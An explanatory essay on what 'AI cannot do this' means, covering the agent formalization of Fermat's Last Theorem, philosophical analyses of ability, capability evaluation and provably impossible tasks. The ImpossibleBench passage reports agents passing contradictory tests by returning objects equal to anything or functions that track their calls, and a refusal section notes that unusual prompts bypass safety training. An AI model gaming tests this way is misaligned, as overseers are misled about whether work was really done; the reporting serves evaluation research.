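# What AI agents cannot do, what they can do only with great effort, and what nobody has tried

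## Three meanings of "AI cannot do this"

An inability claim is a statement that a particular AI system cannot do a particular task under stated conditions. Engineers rely on such claims when they decide what to automate, and safety researchers rely on them when they argue that a system is not dangerous. But a speaker who says "cannot" may mean that no amount of effort would succeed, that success would take a great deal of effort, or only that nobody has seriously tried. Each meaning needs its own evidence, and listeners often assume a different meaning from the one the speaker intended.

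One example from mathematics is the task of formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. To formalize it is to rewrite it in a language, such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Lean is an example of a checker, meaning any procedure that can tell a correct result from a wrong one. The rewriting takes long because a proof for human readers skips obvious steps and builds on centuries of earlier work, while Lean needs every step and starts from the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized, much of it in a library called Mathlib. Written out in full, the proof runs to two or three thousand pages.

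Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads the human effort to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In his talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* on 8 April (Buzzard, 2026), he explained why AI was not ready to do this. The proof needs intricate definitions that Mathlib lacked, and he said that "AI cannot autoformalize these things yet." In August, a team of AI agents belonging to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, formalized the whole proof in eleven days.

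The April sentence may have meant that no AI system of that month would have produced the definitions however long it ran, or that one might have, but with so much effort that the exercise was pointless. Most of Buzzard's evidence, though, concerned what people had attempted so far. Every recent success he listed used definitions that were already in Mathlib or easy to write down, and he remarked that companies choose targets that look impressive and work. He had also run a small trial, asking an AI to formalize the definition of Hilbert modular forms, which his version of the proof requires. The first answer was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition by hand. Three prompts are weak evidence of any limit, and answers that improve with each complaint suggest that the task takes effort more than that it is out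 of reach. Buzzard did say "yet", and he added that he did not know when things would change.

### Infeasible, hard and untried

A task is *infeasible* for a system if the system cannot do it under the stated conditions, however much effort is spent. The August run produced small examples when the agents broke the theorem into thousands of intermediate statements, some of which were false. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before work on it began, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement, so more agents or more days would not have made it possible to prove them.

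A task is *hard* if the system can do it, but only with great effort or a low rate of success. The theorem as a whole was hard in this sense for the agents that formalized it.

A task is *untried* if no AI system has made a serious attempt at it. "Serious" is necessarily vague, but roughly, a serious attempt needs a capable current system, suitable software, a budget in proportion to the task, and some way to check the result. Buzzard's three prompts were not a serious attempt at the theorem, and he did not present them as one.

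It is tempting to line the three words up by strength, with untried as the mildest and infeasible as the most severe. That is a mistake. Infeasible and hard describe a task in relation to a system. Untried describes what people know about the task, and an untried task may turn out to be easy, hard or infeasible. The two questions cross:

| What is true of the task | Nobody has made a serious attempt | Somebody has made a serious attempt |
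|---|---|---|
| Easy for the system | Untried; the first serious attempt would succeed cheaply | Cheap success, again and again |
| Hard for the system | Untried; a quick trial would probably fail. Example: formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, before Anthropic's agents first worked on it | Success at a high price or among many failures. Example: the same task in August 2026 |
| Infeasible for the system | Untried; every attempt would fail. Example: a false statement that no agent has started on | Failure every time, which can also happen with a very hard task |

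As the middle column shows, in every case an observer sees no result. The lack of a success therefore does not, by itself, predict how the first serious attempt will go.

Writers on AI have drawn parts of this distinction under other names. Latent Space's 2022 essay *What is AGI-hard* proposed the label "AGI-hard" for tasks that builders should assume are impossible until artificial general intelligence exists, and distinguished them from things AI is "totally capable of, but just can't do yet". The sorting rested largely on intuition. For example, a language tutor that adjusts its level to a hesitant learner became a candidate for AGI-hard after a trial of one app built on GPT-3. Chatbots now adjust their level to the learner on request.

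### The five blanks in an inability claim

Whether a task counts as infeasible or hard depends on conditions that people tend to leave out. A complete claim that AI cannot do a task specifies the system, the tools, the budget, the success condition, and the date. For the August run, these were as follows.

The first thing to specify is the system, because "AI" is too vague. A *model* is the trained network alone, which takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is a model together with the software, tools and memory that let it act over many steps. The software around the model is the *scaffold*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. It changes the model, so a fine-tuned version counts as a different system. In August the system was dozens of agents, all running an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable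 to its Claude Fable 5.1.

The agents had Lean, Mathlib and a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, describes its core as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used this tree to decide what to prove next. They also adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects, including Buzzard's. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

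The budget was eleven days and about six billion output tokens. A *token* is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this many tokens would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price. The article offers the figure as an illustration, because Anthropic was not billed for using its own model.

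The success condition is the rule that decides whether an attempt counts. Here Lean had to accept a proof of the theorem exactly as Mathlib states it, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard compiled the code and ran a separate checking program on it himself, then reported in his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that "it checks out". He also noted that the theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. Such a list is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing systems.

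If the date blank is filled in with August 2026, the verdict is that the task was hard and the system did it. The verdict is different for other dates.

The first meaning is that AI cannot do the task with the tools it has. Anthropic's agents failed to formalize the theorem before they had Prove2Me. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. If the company had given up then, it could have reported in good faith that its agents were unable to do it. The Next Web calls the platform the only thing that changed between failure and success. Anthropic also credits the switch to Prove2Me, but it describes no controlled comparison, and about 7% of the final proof, leaving out boilerplate, came from the failed attempts. Buzzard's slides *Where is mathematics going?* give a cleaner but much smaller example, in which a "raw" language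 model could not multiply two ten-digit numbers accurately until it could write a few lines of Python and have a computer run them.

Now suppose that the system is the model alone, answering once, with no scaffold. The August proof has 13 million lines, far more than fits into a single reply. Writing out that proof is therefore infeasible for the bare model, however good its mathematics. (A proof short enough to fit may exist. Nobody has found one.)

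Agents with the same ability can succeed or fail depending on their budget. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to finish one ingredient, a 1970s theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. A five-day limit would have ended the run without a proof, and anyone who read the plan would have expected a long wait. On a much smaller budget, the task counts as "untried". Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days. They think consumer subscriptions can produce major results with the right scaffold, but they report no such attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem.

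Changing the success condition changes the verdict most. Suppose the rule were only that Lean displays its check marks beside the theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny piece of code that met this condition. The security company had found a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text strings. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled code returns the entire original string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The task is therefore easy under the loose rule for anyone who knows the trick. The stricter rule excludes the bogus proof because it depends on a fourth axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler.

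The rule can also be made stricter. Anthropic concedes that its proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept, so the task "contribute a proof of the theorem to Mathlib" remains undone. In April, Buzzard challenged the AI community to formalize Mazur's theorem. The August agents proved the case that their argument required, and whether that meets the challenge depends on whether he meant the whole theorem.

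Finally, the date of a claim matters. The August run used a model that may not have existed in April, so its success does not refute what Buzzard said then. No one has reported trying the full task with the systems of April 2026, and probably no one will, because there is little reason to go back and run them.

People usually change several conditions at once. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports a second formalization of the theorem that took 28.7 hours and a third as many output tokens as the first. The team had grown to 1,000 agents running a newer model, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer. The agents also received a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas that the August run had already proved, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the newer model and how much from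 this head start. Runs can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the agents. In the same report, when teams of 100 shared a single machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out.

The blanks also help with vaguer complaints. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, collected everyday jobs that the AI of the time seemed likely to struggle with, such as planning a child's summer. It then asked whether the missing abilities would come from a better prompt, more scaffolding, the next generation of models, or a new architecture. Each answer is a guess about which blank has to change, and someone can test it by changing that blank.

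### Two early examples

People have made claims about what computers cannot do for as long as computers have existed. Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream and "do something really new". He observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, narrow in purpose and short of storage. He also discussed Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe the machine could do so, but added that it might have had the ability anyway.

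In their 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the perceptron, an early neural network, can compute. Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry* gives the best-known limit, which is that a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single-layer network multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 when the sum exceeds a threshold t. Two zeros must give 0, so t is at least 0. Either input alone must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ each exceed t, and their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t. But then two ones also give 1, which is wrong. No amount of training or data can change this, so the task is infeasible for that system.

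The proof covered networks with one layer. Minsky and Papert offered no proof for networks with several layers, only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Neural networks fell out of favour for a time. Papert later retold the episode as the story of Snow White in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill her and the book as the weapon. A second layer is enough to compute "exclusive or", and the models behind today's agents have many layers.

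## What it means for an AI system to be able to do a task

A claim can fill in all five blanks and still leave open what would make it true. Suppose a named model, with named tools and a fixed budget, gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts, or gives it only because it memorised the answer in training, or declines to answer at all. Whether that model "can" do the task depends on what "can" means. Philosophers and linguists have long argued about this, mostly using examples about people, such as golfers and swimmers, and much of what they found applies to AI systems.

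### "Can" depends on the circumstances

On the standard analysis, a system can do X if it does X in at least one of the circumstances the speaker has in mind. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) traces this idea to the philosophers Risto Hilpinen and David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer. According to Kratzer's *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean* (1977), something must happen if it follows logically from certain facts, and it can happen if those facts do not rule it out. Speakers usually don't say which facts they mean.

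The formal version uses possible worlds, where a world is one complete way that things might be:

"S can φ" is true in world w if and only if S does φ in at least one world in Best(w).

Here φ is any action, and Best(w) is the set of worlds that count. For claims about ability, these are usually worlds where the relevant circumstances and S's built-in features are the same as in w. Two people can accept the formula and still disagree about what a system can do if they put different worlds in the set.

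Lewis's own example was speaking Finnish. He could speak it and an ape could not, given only the facts about his larynx and nervous system. Given also that he had never learned Finnish, he could not speak it either. Both statements are true, as long as the set of facts stays the same throughout an argument. Likewise, the language model that needed Python to multiply ten-digit numbers can do it only if the permitted circumstances include running code.

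"Cannot" is a much stronger claim on this analysis, because it is true only if S fails in every permitted circumstance. A single success refutes it, while a failure is evidence only about the circumstances in which it happened.

The analysis makes "can" claims true too easily. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, so if "compatible" means logically compatible, Lewis's verdict about himself is wrong. Holding the laws of nature fixed as well would not help much, since a person making random noises might produce a Finnish sentence. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. A bullseye is compatible with everything about her, so the standard analysis makes her claim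 plainly true. To most people it does not sound plainly true, although it is plainly true that a bullseye can happen.

Counting only normal worlds does not help either. Susie can say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, although saying it would be at least as abnormal for her as hitting the bullseye.

### General ability and ability on one occasion

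*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) distinguishes a *general ability* from a *specific ability* to do something on a particular occasion. It uses the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who has been tied to a chair. Ben still has the general ability to swim, but he lacks the specific ability to swim while he is tied up. On a common view that goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity.

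*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), applies the distinction to language models. If a model writes convincing phishing emails and a filter catches every one, the model keeps its general ability, but the model and filter together lack it.

English makes it easy to confuse a single success with a general ability, because "able to" can describe either. Boylan and Schultheis observe in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" implies, on one prominent reading, that he did lift it. Similarly, "the agents were able to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem" reports an event, but "AI agents are able to formalize long proofs" ascribes a general ability, which would need to be supported by successes on a range of theorems.

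Kittle argues that the speaker's intentions, rather than a fixed set of normal conditions, determine which conditions count when we say that a system has a general ability. In Kittle's example, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Each has the ability, but no single set of conditions would let both of them memorise the cards, and nobody could say which music is normal for the task. Sometimes the speaker is asking about abnormal conditions, like an army lieutenant who asks whether a bridge will hold a company marching in step. Safety researchers who ask whether a model can write malware often have abnormal conditions in mind too, because they care about what it will do for a user who has worked hard to get round its training.

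### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin start with a naive test, in which a tester asks a model one question under one set of conditions and concludes that it has the ability only if it answers correctly. They explain what is wrong with this test using an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Kevin might get one vase right by luck, so an account of ability needs to include *reliability*. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. The extreme case is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with all tokens equally likely. UNIFORM might give any answer that a language model gives, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. On the standard analysis with no limits on the circumstances,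 UNIFORM can do whatever any language model can do. But Harding and Sharadin hold that very few ability claims are true of it.

Kevin might also fail because the room is dark, even though he still has the skill. His underlying ability is called *competence*, and what he shows on the day is called *performance*. An account of ability should explain how a model's competence can stay the same while its results vary greatly with the method of testing. Models score better on many tasks after a few worked examples, or when the prompt leads them to write out their reasoning. One team improved results on a set of abstract puzzles only by changing how the software cut the text into tokens. Finding conditions like these is part of *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

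The last requirement is *non-coincidence*, which Kevin would fail if he had memorised these particular vases, or if he were sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case, the early language model BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. "The judge thanked the lawyer" shares every word with "the lawyer thanked the judge" but does not follow from it. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped.

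### The conditional analysis

G. E. Moore made an old alternative to the standard analysis prominent in the early twentieth century, using the verb "choose". In the version later philosophers settled on, S can do φ if and only if S would do φ if S tried. This handles Susie's case well, because it is not clearly true that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and so not clearly true that she can.

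Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. They first fix a way of testing the task, which supplies a stock of *queries* (the individual test cases) and a success condition for each. Their definition is then as follows:

A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across queries when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing that task.

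They call the if-clause "trying" as shorthand, and the argument does not depend on whether a model tries in the way a person does. An output can be directed at a task and still be wrong.

Without the if-clause, the definition would require only that the model reliably succeeds under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that this is what most people in machine learning mean by a capability. But the background conditions include the prompting strategy, which is any procedure for turning a query into the text the model receives. A tester could choose a strategy that writes the answer into the prompt, and a model that copied it out would then count as able to do the task. The if-clause excludes this case because the best explanation of the output is that the model was copying.

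### Testing for trying: 23 + 34

To find out what an output is directed at, Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input and watching what happens. An output counts as directed at the task if it meets two conditions:

1. The model gives a different output after changes that matter to the task.
2. The model gives the same output after changes that do not matter to the task.

In an addition problem, replacing 23 with 24 changes the correct answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" does not. The test is applied to three prompts that all get the answer 57.

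| Prompt | Expected after 23 becomes 24 | Expected after "+" becomes "plus" | What explains the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| The same question, after an instruction to output 57 whatever the user asks | 57 | 57 | Repeating the number in the instruction |
| The same question, after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Picking at random |

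The tester can also check the rival explanations. If the model is only repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number should change the output.

One change of each kind is not enough to rule out luck. A model that picks at random, with equal probability, from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 has a 10/11 chance of changing its answer after the first change and a 1/11 chance of staying at 57 after the second, so it passes both about 8% of the time. Two more rewordings bring this below 0.1%.

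A model can pass the test with wrong answers. If it gives 56 for 23 + 34, 57 for 24 + 34, and 56 again for "the sum of 23 and 34", it is trying to add and getting it wrong. Such errors count against its ability to add in a way that a refusal or a change of subject does not.

The test works best for tasks like addition. In translation, almost any rewording changes the text to be translated, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. The test also cannot distinguish two processes that give the same outputs under all conditions, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may then have to look at the model's internal workings.

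### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin build the test into a procedure for deciding whether a model has an ability.

1. Fix a way of testing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every query through the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
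5. If there is some set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it has the ability. If there is no such set, conclude that it does not.

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 sums under a bare prompt, and 40 of the outputs pass the test for trying. Of these, 38 are correct. The tester discards the other 60, all of which are wrong. The tester then adds a few worked examples to the prompt, and now 95 outputs pass and 90 are correct. The raw score rises from 38% to 90%, but the success rate among the outputs that pass is about 95% both times. The examples got the model to try more of the sums but did not make it better at adding. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples often help in this way, whereas prompts that make a model write out its reasoning raise its chance of success once it is trying. They also warn that a verdict is weaker when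 the tester has to discard most of the outputs.

Testers often give every model the same prompt to make the comparison fair. But if two models work best with different prompts, the choice of prompt can decide which one scores higher. Harding and Sharadin would let each model have the conditions that suit it best, provided that it is trying to do the task under them.

Step 5 has a gap because the definition covers every possible set of background conditions, and the tester has examined only some of them. The model has the ability if any of the tested conditions works. If none works, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right conditions, so the strength of a negative verdict depends on how thoroughly the tester searched.

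### Luck, memory and refusal

UNIFORM does poorly under this protocol. Its outputs change no matter what the tester does to the input, so nearly all of them fail the second condition, including the occasional correct answer.

It is harder to judge whether a model can do a task when it has memorised the answers. In a 2023 evaluation of causal reasoning, researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised one of the standard datasets, a collection of cause-and-effect pairs. A tester can catch a model that repeats stored answers by giving it new examples, which it will fail. But it is unclear how different an example has to be to count as new, and when a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders have to guess. A model that has memorised answers can sometimes still be said to have the ability. For example, a model that had stored the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers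 would pass any test of two-digit addition. Harding and Sharadin accept that somebody who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. They would also grant a specific ability to a model that had memorised only some of the answers but never met any other questions in use.

The conditional analysis is most useful for refusals. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the developers use their preferences to adjust the model. A model trained this way may decline to write hate speech almost every time. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training mostly changes how often the model tries, not whether it succeeds when it does. Their evidence is that unusual prompts can bypass the training and that a little further training undoes it. (The second point is indirect evidence, since a fine-tuned model is a different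 system.) A tester who counted refusals as failures would report an inability that someone could disprove with a clever prompt. Harding and Sharadin also recommend measuring how often a model tries, which may matter more than what it could do when a product is in ordinary use.

Now suppose the training worked perfectly, and no prompt could make the model try. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this is a problem for their analysis. It is a version of the best-known objection to conditional analyses.

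### Objections to conditional analyses

Keith Lehrer raised the objection in 1968. Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy. If he tried to take a piece from the bowl in front of him, he would succeed, but his aversion prevents him from trying. The conditional is therefore true even though Larry is not able to take a piece.

Austin (1956), in *Ifs and Cans*, had already attacked Moore's version with a different argument. "I pant if I run" implies that if I am not panting, I am not running, but "I can if I choose" does not imply that if I cannot, I do not choose to. It implies that I can, whether I choose to or not, much as "there are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them" implies that there are biscuits. This is a good argument against reading a hidden condition into the grammar of "can". It is weaker against a proposal about what makes a "can" statement true, as Austin recognised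 when he distinguished the two kinds of theory.

Mandelkern and colleagues adapt another example from Austin, in which a skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, even though he was able to make it. This is not much of a problem for Harding and Sharadin, because they require reliable success over many queries, and one miss does not refute that. But people fail at some things whenever they try to do them. For example, David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but not if he concentrates on it.

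Mandelkern and colleagues respond to these cases by changing what the person has to try. On their account, S can do φ if there is some *practically available* action such that S would do φ if S tried to do that action. Roughly, an action is practically available if S could reasonably decide in favour of it as a way of doing φ or of not doing φ. David can breathe normally because he can work on a paper, and he would breathe normally if he tried to do that. Taking the candy is not practically available to Larry, so he cannot take it.

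They also discuss a case that resembles elicitation. Lizzie is on a falling plane, in front of a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel, but she does not know which is which. Can she turn on the autopilot? Given what she knows, she would be wrong to say yes. Given all the facts, there is a button she can press that would do it. Harding and Sharadin's definition is like the second answer, since a model has an ability if suitable conditions exist, whether or not anybody has found them. A user who needs the task done today is in Lizzie's position, because an option that works is of no use to someone who can't identify it.

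Critics of practical availability have changed Larry's story. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, imagine a woman whose therapist has misled her into thinking that she has no phobia. She could reasonably decide to take the candy, but she still cannot take it. Kittle changes the story in the same way and also argues that the analysis is circular, because in the conditional analyses that work best, trying to do something is just acting, under another description. Asking whether Larry can try is therefore asking again what he can do, which the analysis was supposed to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify "can" rather than reduce it to something else, but Kittle does not think this helps. He argues that if the added condition really explains what it is to be able to try, it explains ability by itself and the conditional is unnecessary. He also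 notes that asteroids and enzymes can do things, though they do not try to do anything.

Some of this does not apply to language models. Harding and Sharadin define trying by how outputs respond to changes in the input, so their definition does not require the model to have a will. They also suggest that an action is practically available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. A tester can estimate that likelihood without first deciding what the model is able to do, which greatly weakens the charge of circularity. The conditional is still useful because it distinguishes a model that seldom tries but nearly always succeeds when it does from one that always tries and usually fails.

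The drawback is that ability becomes a matter of degree. Under ordinary sampling, almost any text has a probability above zero, so a model that seems never to attempt a task usually has an extremely small chance of attempting it. Someone has to decide how small a chance still counts as ability, which will depend on how many times the user can run the model.

### Is the scaffold part of the system?

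All of this assumes that it is clear what has the ability. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that might come next. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that picks a token from the scores, hidden instructions from the developer, filters and tools. They call this choice largely a matter of convention. As a rule of thumb, they say a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. They would count a sufficiently complex scaffold as creating a new model.

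The choice between the model and the agent as the subject affects how one describes Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. If the subject is the model, it is able to formalize the proof because it does so in at least one scaffold, Prove2Me. The failed attempts before Prove2Me were then failures of performance. (The earlier verdict on the bare model still stands, because it concerns the model without a scaffold.) If the subject is the agent, the scaffold is part of it, so the agents before and after Prove2Me are different systems, and the success of the later ones does not show that the earlier ones could have formalized the proof.

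A claim that an agent cannot do a task is also much easier to support than the same claim about a model. To show that a model cannot do a task, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, one would have to rule out every scaffold, including those nobody has built. An agent's scaffold is fixed, so the tester only has to vary things like the prompt, the budget and the machines. But the claim is narrower, and a new scaffold can make it irrelevant within weeks.

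The test for trying takes longer with agents, however. Changing one number in an addition prompt and running it again takes almost no time, but changing one hypothesis of Fermat's Last Theorem and running the agents again could take another eleven days. Harding and Sharadin leave open what the right test would be for systems that have language models as components. One possible test is to read the log of a long run, which contains far more evidence of what the agents were working on than the final output does.

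## Tasks that no agent could complete as set

A tester usually has to try many prompts and scaffolds without success before concluding that a model lacks an ability. This search is unnecessary for tasks that no agent could complete as set. The requirements may contradict each other, the task may call for a program that cannot exist, or the agent may lack information, a tool or a permission that every solution needs. These obstacles would stop any agent, however it is built, whereas another kind of system might overcome a limit specific to transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models). The tasks differ in what would have to change to make them possible.

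### Contradictory requirements

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made ordinary programming tasks impossible by altering their tests. For example, if the original test requires f(2) to equal 4, the altered set also requires it to equal 5. A function has one value for each input, so no program can pass both tests. More time or better tools would not help, and the task can be completed only if someone removes one of the requirements.

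This short proof assumes that f returns an ordinary number, and the same number every time. Some agents got round it by returning a special object that counts as equal to anything, or by making the function record its calls so that it could return different values for the same input. These programs pass the tests but do not do what the written description asks. Zhong and colleagues had told the agents to put the description first, so they counted every pass as cheating. The task would be possible if success depended only on passing the tests.

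A contradiction is harder to spot when one requirement is in English and the other is in code. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, call a task conflicted if no program f satisfies both the description D and the tests T:

¬∃f. Spec_D(f) ∧ Test_T(f)

Biyani and Dvijotham's system tries to prove that a task's description and tests conflict before any agent attempts the task. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, a third connects the two translations, and Lean checks that they cannot both hold. They tested the system on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, after corrupting the tests. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced a proof for 51.1% of the tasks. Lean guarantees only that the two translations conflict, so someone still has to check that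 they match the original task. In a manual audit of 60 proofs, the translations matched the task in 52.

A request can also conflict with the facts. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asked for a YouTube video uploaded "46 years ago", although YouTube has existed only since 2005. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling.

### Undecidability

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops instead of running forever. Suppose someone asks an agent to write a program that decides, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. An argument that goes back to Turing shows that this is infeasible:

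1. Suppose such a program exists, and call it H. Given a program P and an input x, H always stops. It outputs "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if it does not.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is P's own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever. If H outputs "no", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "yes" for this case, D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H outputs "no", D stops, so H is wrong again.

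So H cannot exist. The argument depends only on H being a program, so it holds whatever model, scaffold or budget the agent has. An agent that tried to answer all the questions itself would also fail, because it is a program too.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result beyond halting. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written, such as returning a correctly sorted list for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has it.

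The proof turns a decider for the property into a decider for halting. Suppose that programs that never stop lack the property, and let G be a program that has it. To find out whether P halts on x, write a new program Q that first runs P on x, throws away the result, and then behaves exactly like G. If P halts on x, Q has the property. If P does not halt, Q never gets as far as G, so it lacks the property. Deciding whether Q has the property would therefore decide whether P halts on x, which no program can do in general. (If programs that never stop do have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

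Both results rule out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs remain open to analysis. A program that starts from a positive whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 obviously halts. A harder case is a program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n above 2, and stops if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so Wiles's difficult proof of the theorem also showed that this program runs forever.

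No agent can determine whether every possible program or specification is correct, but it can be done for particular ones. Biyani and Dvijotham had their system write specifications for 187 programming tasks that already had human-written ones. Lean proved 180 of them equivalent to the human versions, although no program can decide equivalence for every possible pair.

The person setting the halting task can make it possible in several ways. They can restrict it to simple programs, such as those in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. They can add a time limit, such as a million steps, since running the program for that long shows whether it halts in time. Or they can accept "don't know" as an answer, as Biyani and Dvijotham do when their system can't find a clear conflict.

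### Missing information

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed a task that was impossible because the model had no way of knowing what they wanted. They were testing a method that fine-tunes a model on labels the model produces itself. The method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that contain no plain contradictions, such as poem A being better than poem B and B better than A. It aims to bring out concepts the model has already learned. For judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct, the method worked as well as training on the right answers.

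For the impossible task, researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama to judge which of two poems was better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the pairs so that only one poem in each contained the word "sun", and the researchers always counted that poem as the better one. They didn't tell Llama this rule, and it did no better than random guessing.

This was one method and one model, but a general argument leads to the same result. A second user could send the same poems and instructions but always prefer the poem without the sun. The model would have no way to tell the two users apart, so if it agreed with the first 70% of the time, it would agree with the second 30% of the time. The two figures always add up to 100%, so no system can beat chance for both users. It could beat chance for one of them by luck, or because that user's preference is common. The task would be easy if the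 instructions included a sentence stating the preference.

Information missing from an agent's search tool may be available elsewhere, such as in the model's memory. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) gave agents a search tool covering 21 million Wikipedia passages and hid every passage that could answer the question. Claude Opus 5.5 still answered more than 40% of the questions correctly from memory, so those questions were infeasible only for an agent that had to find the answer by searching.

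### Missing tools and permissions

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up small pieces of software so that their tests would run. Each one needed a package that the agents could not obtain. One such package was on a private server, and the agents had no credentials for it. Working on the software itself would not have helped, but with the credentials the installation would have been routine.

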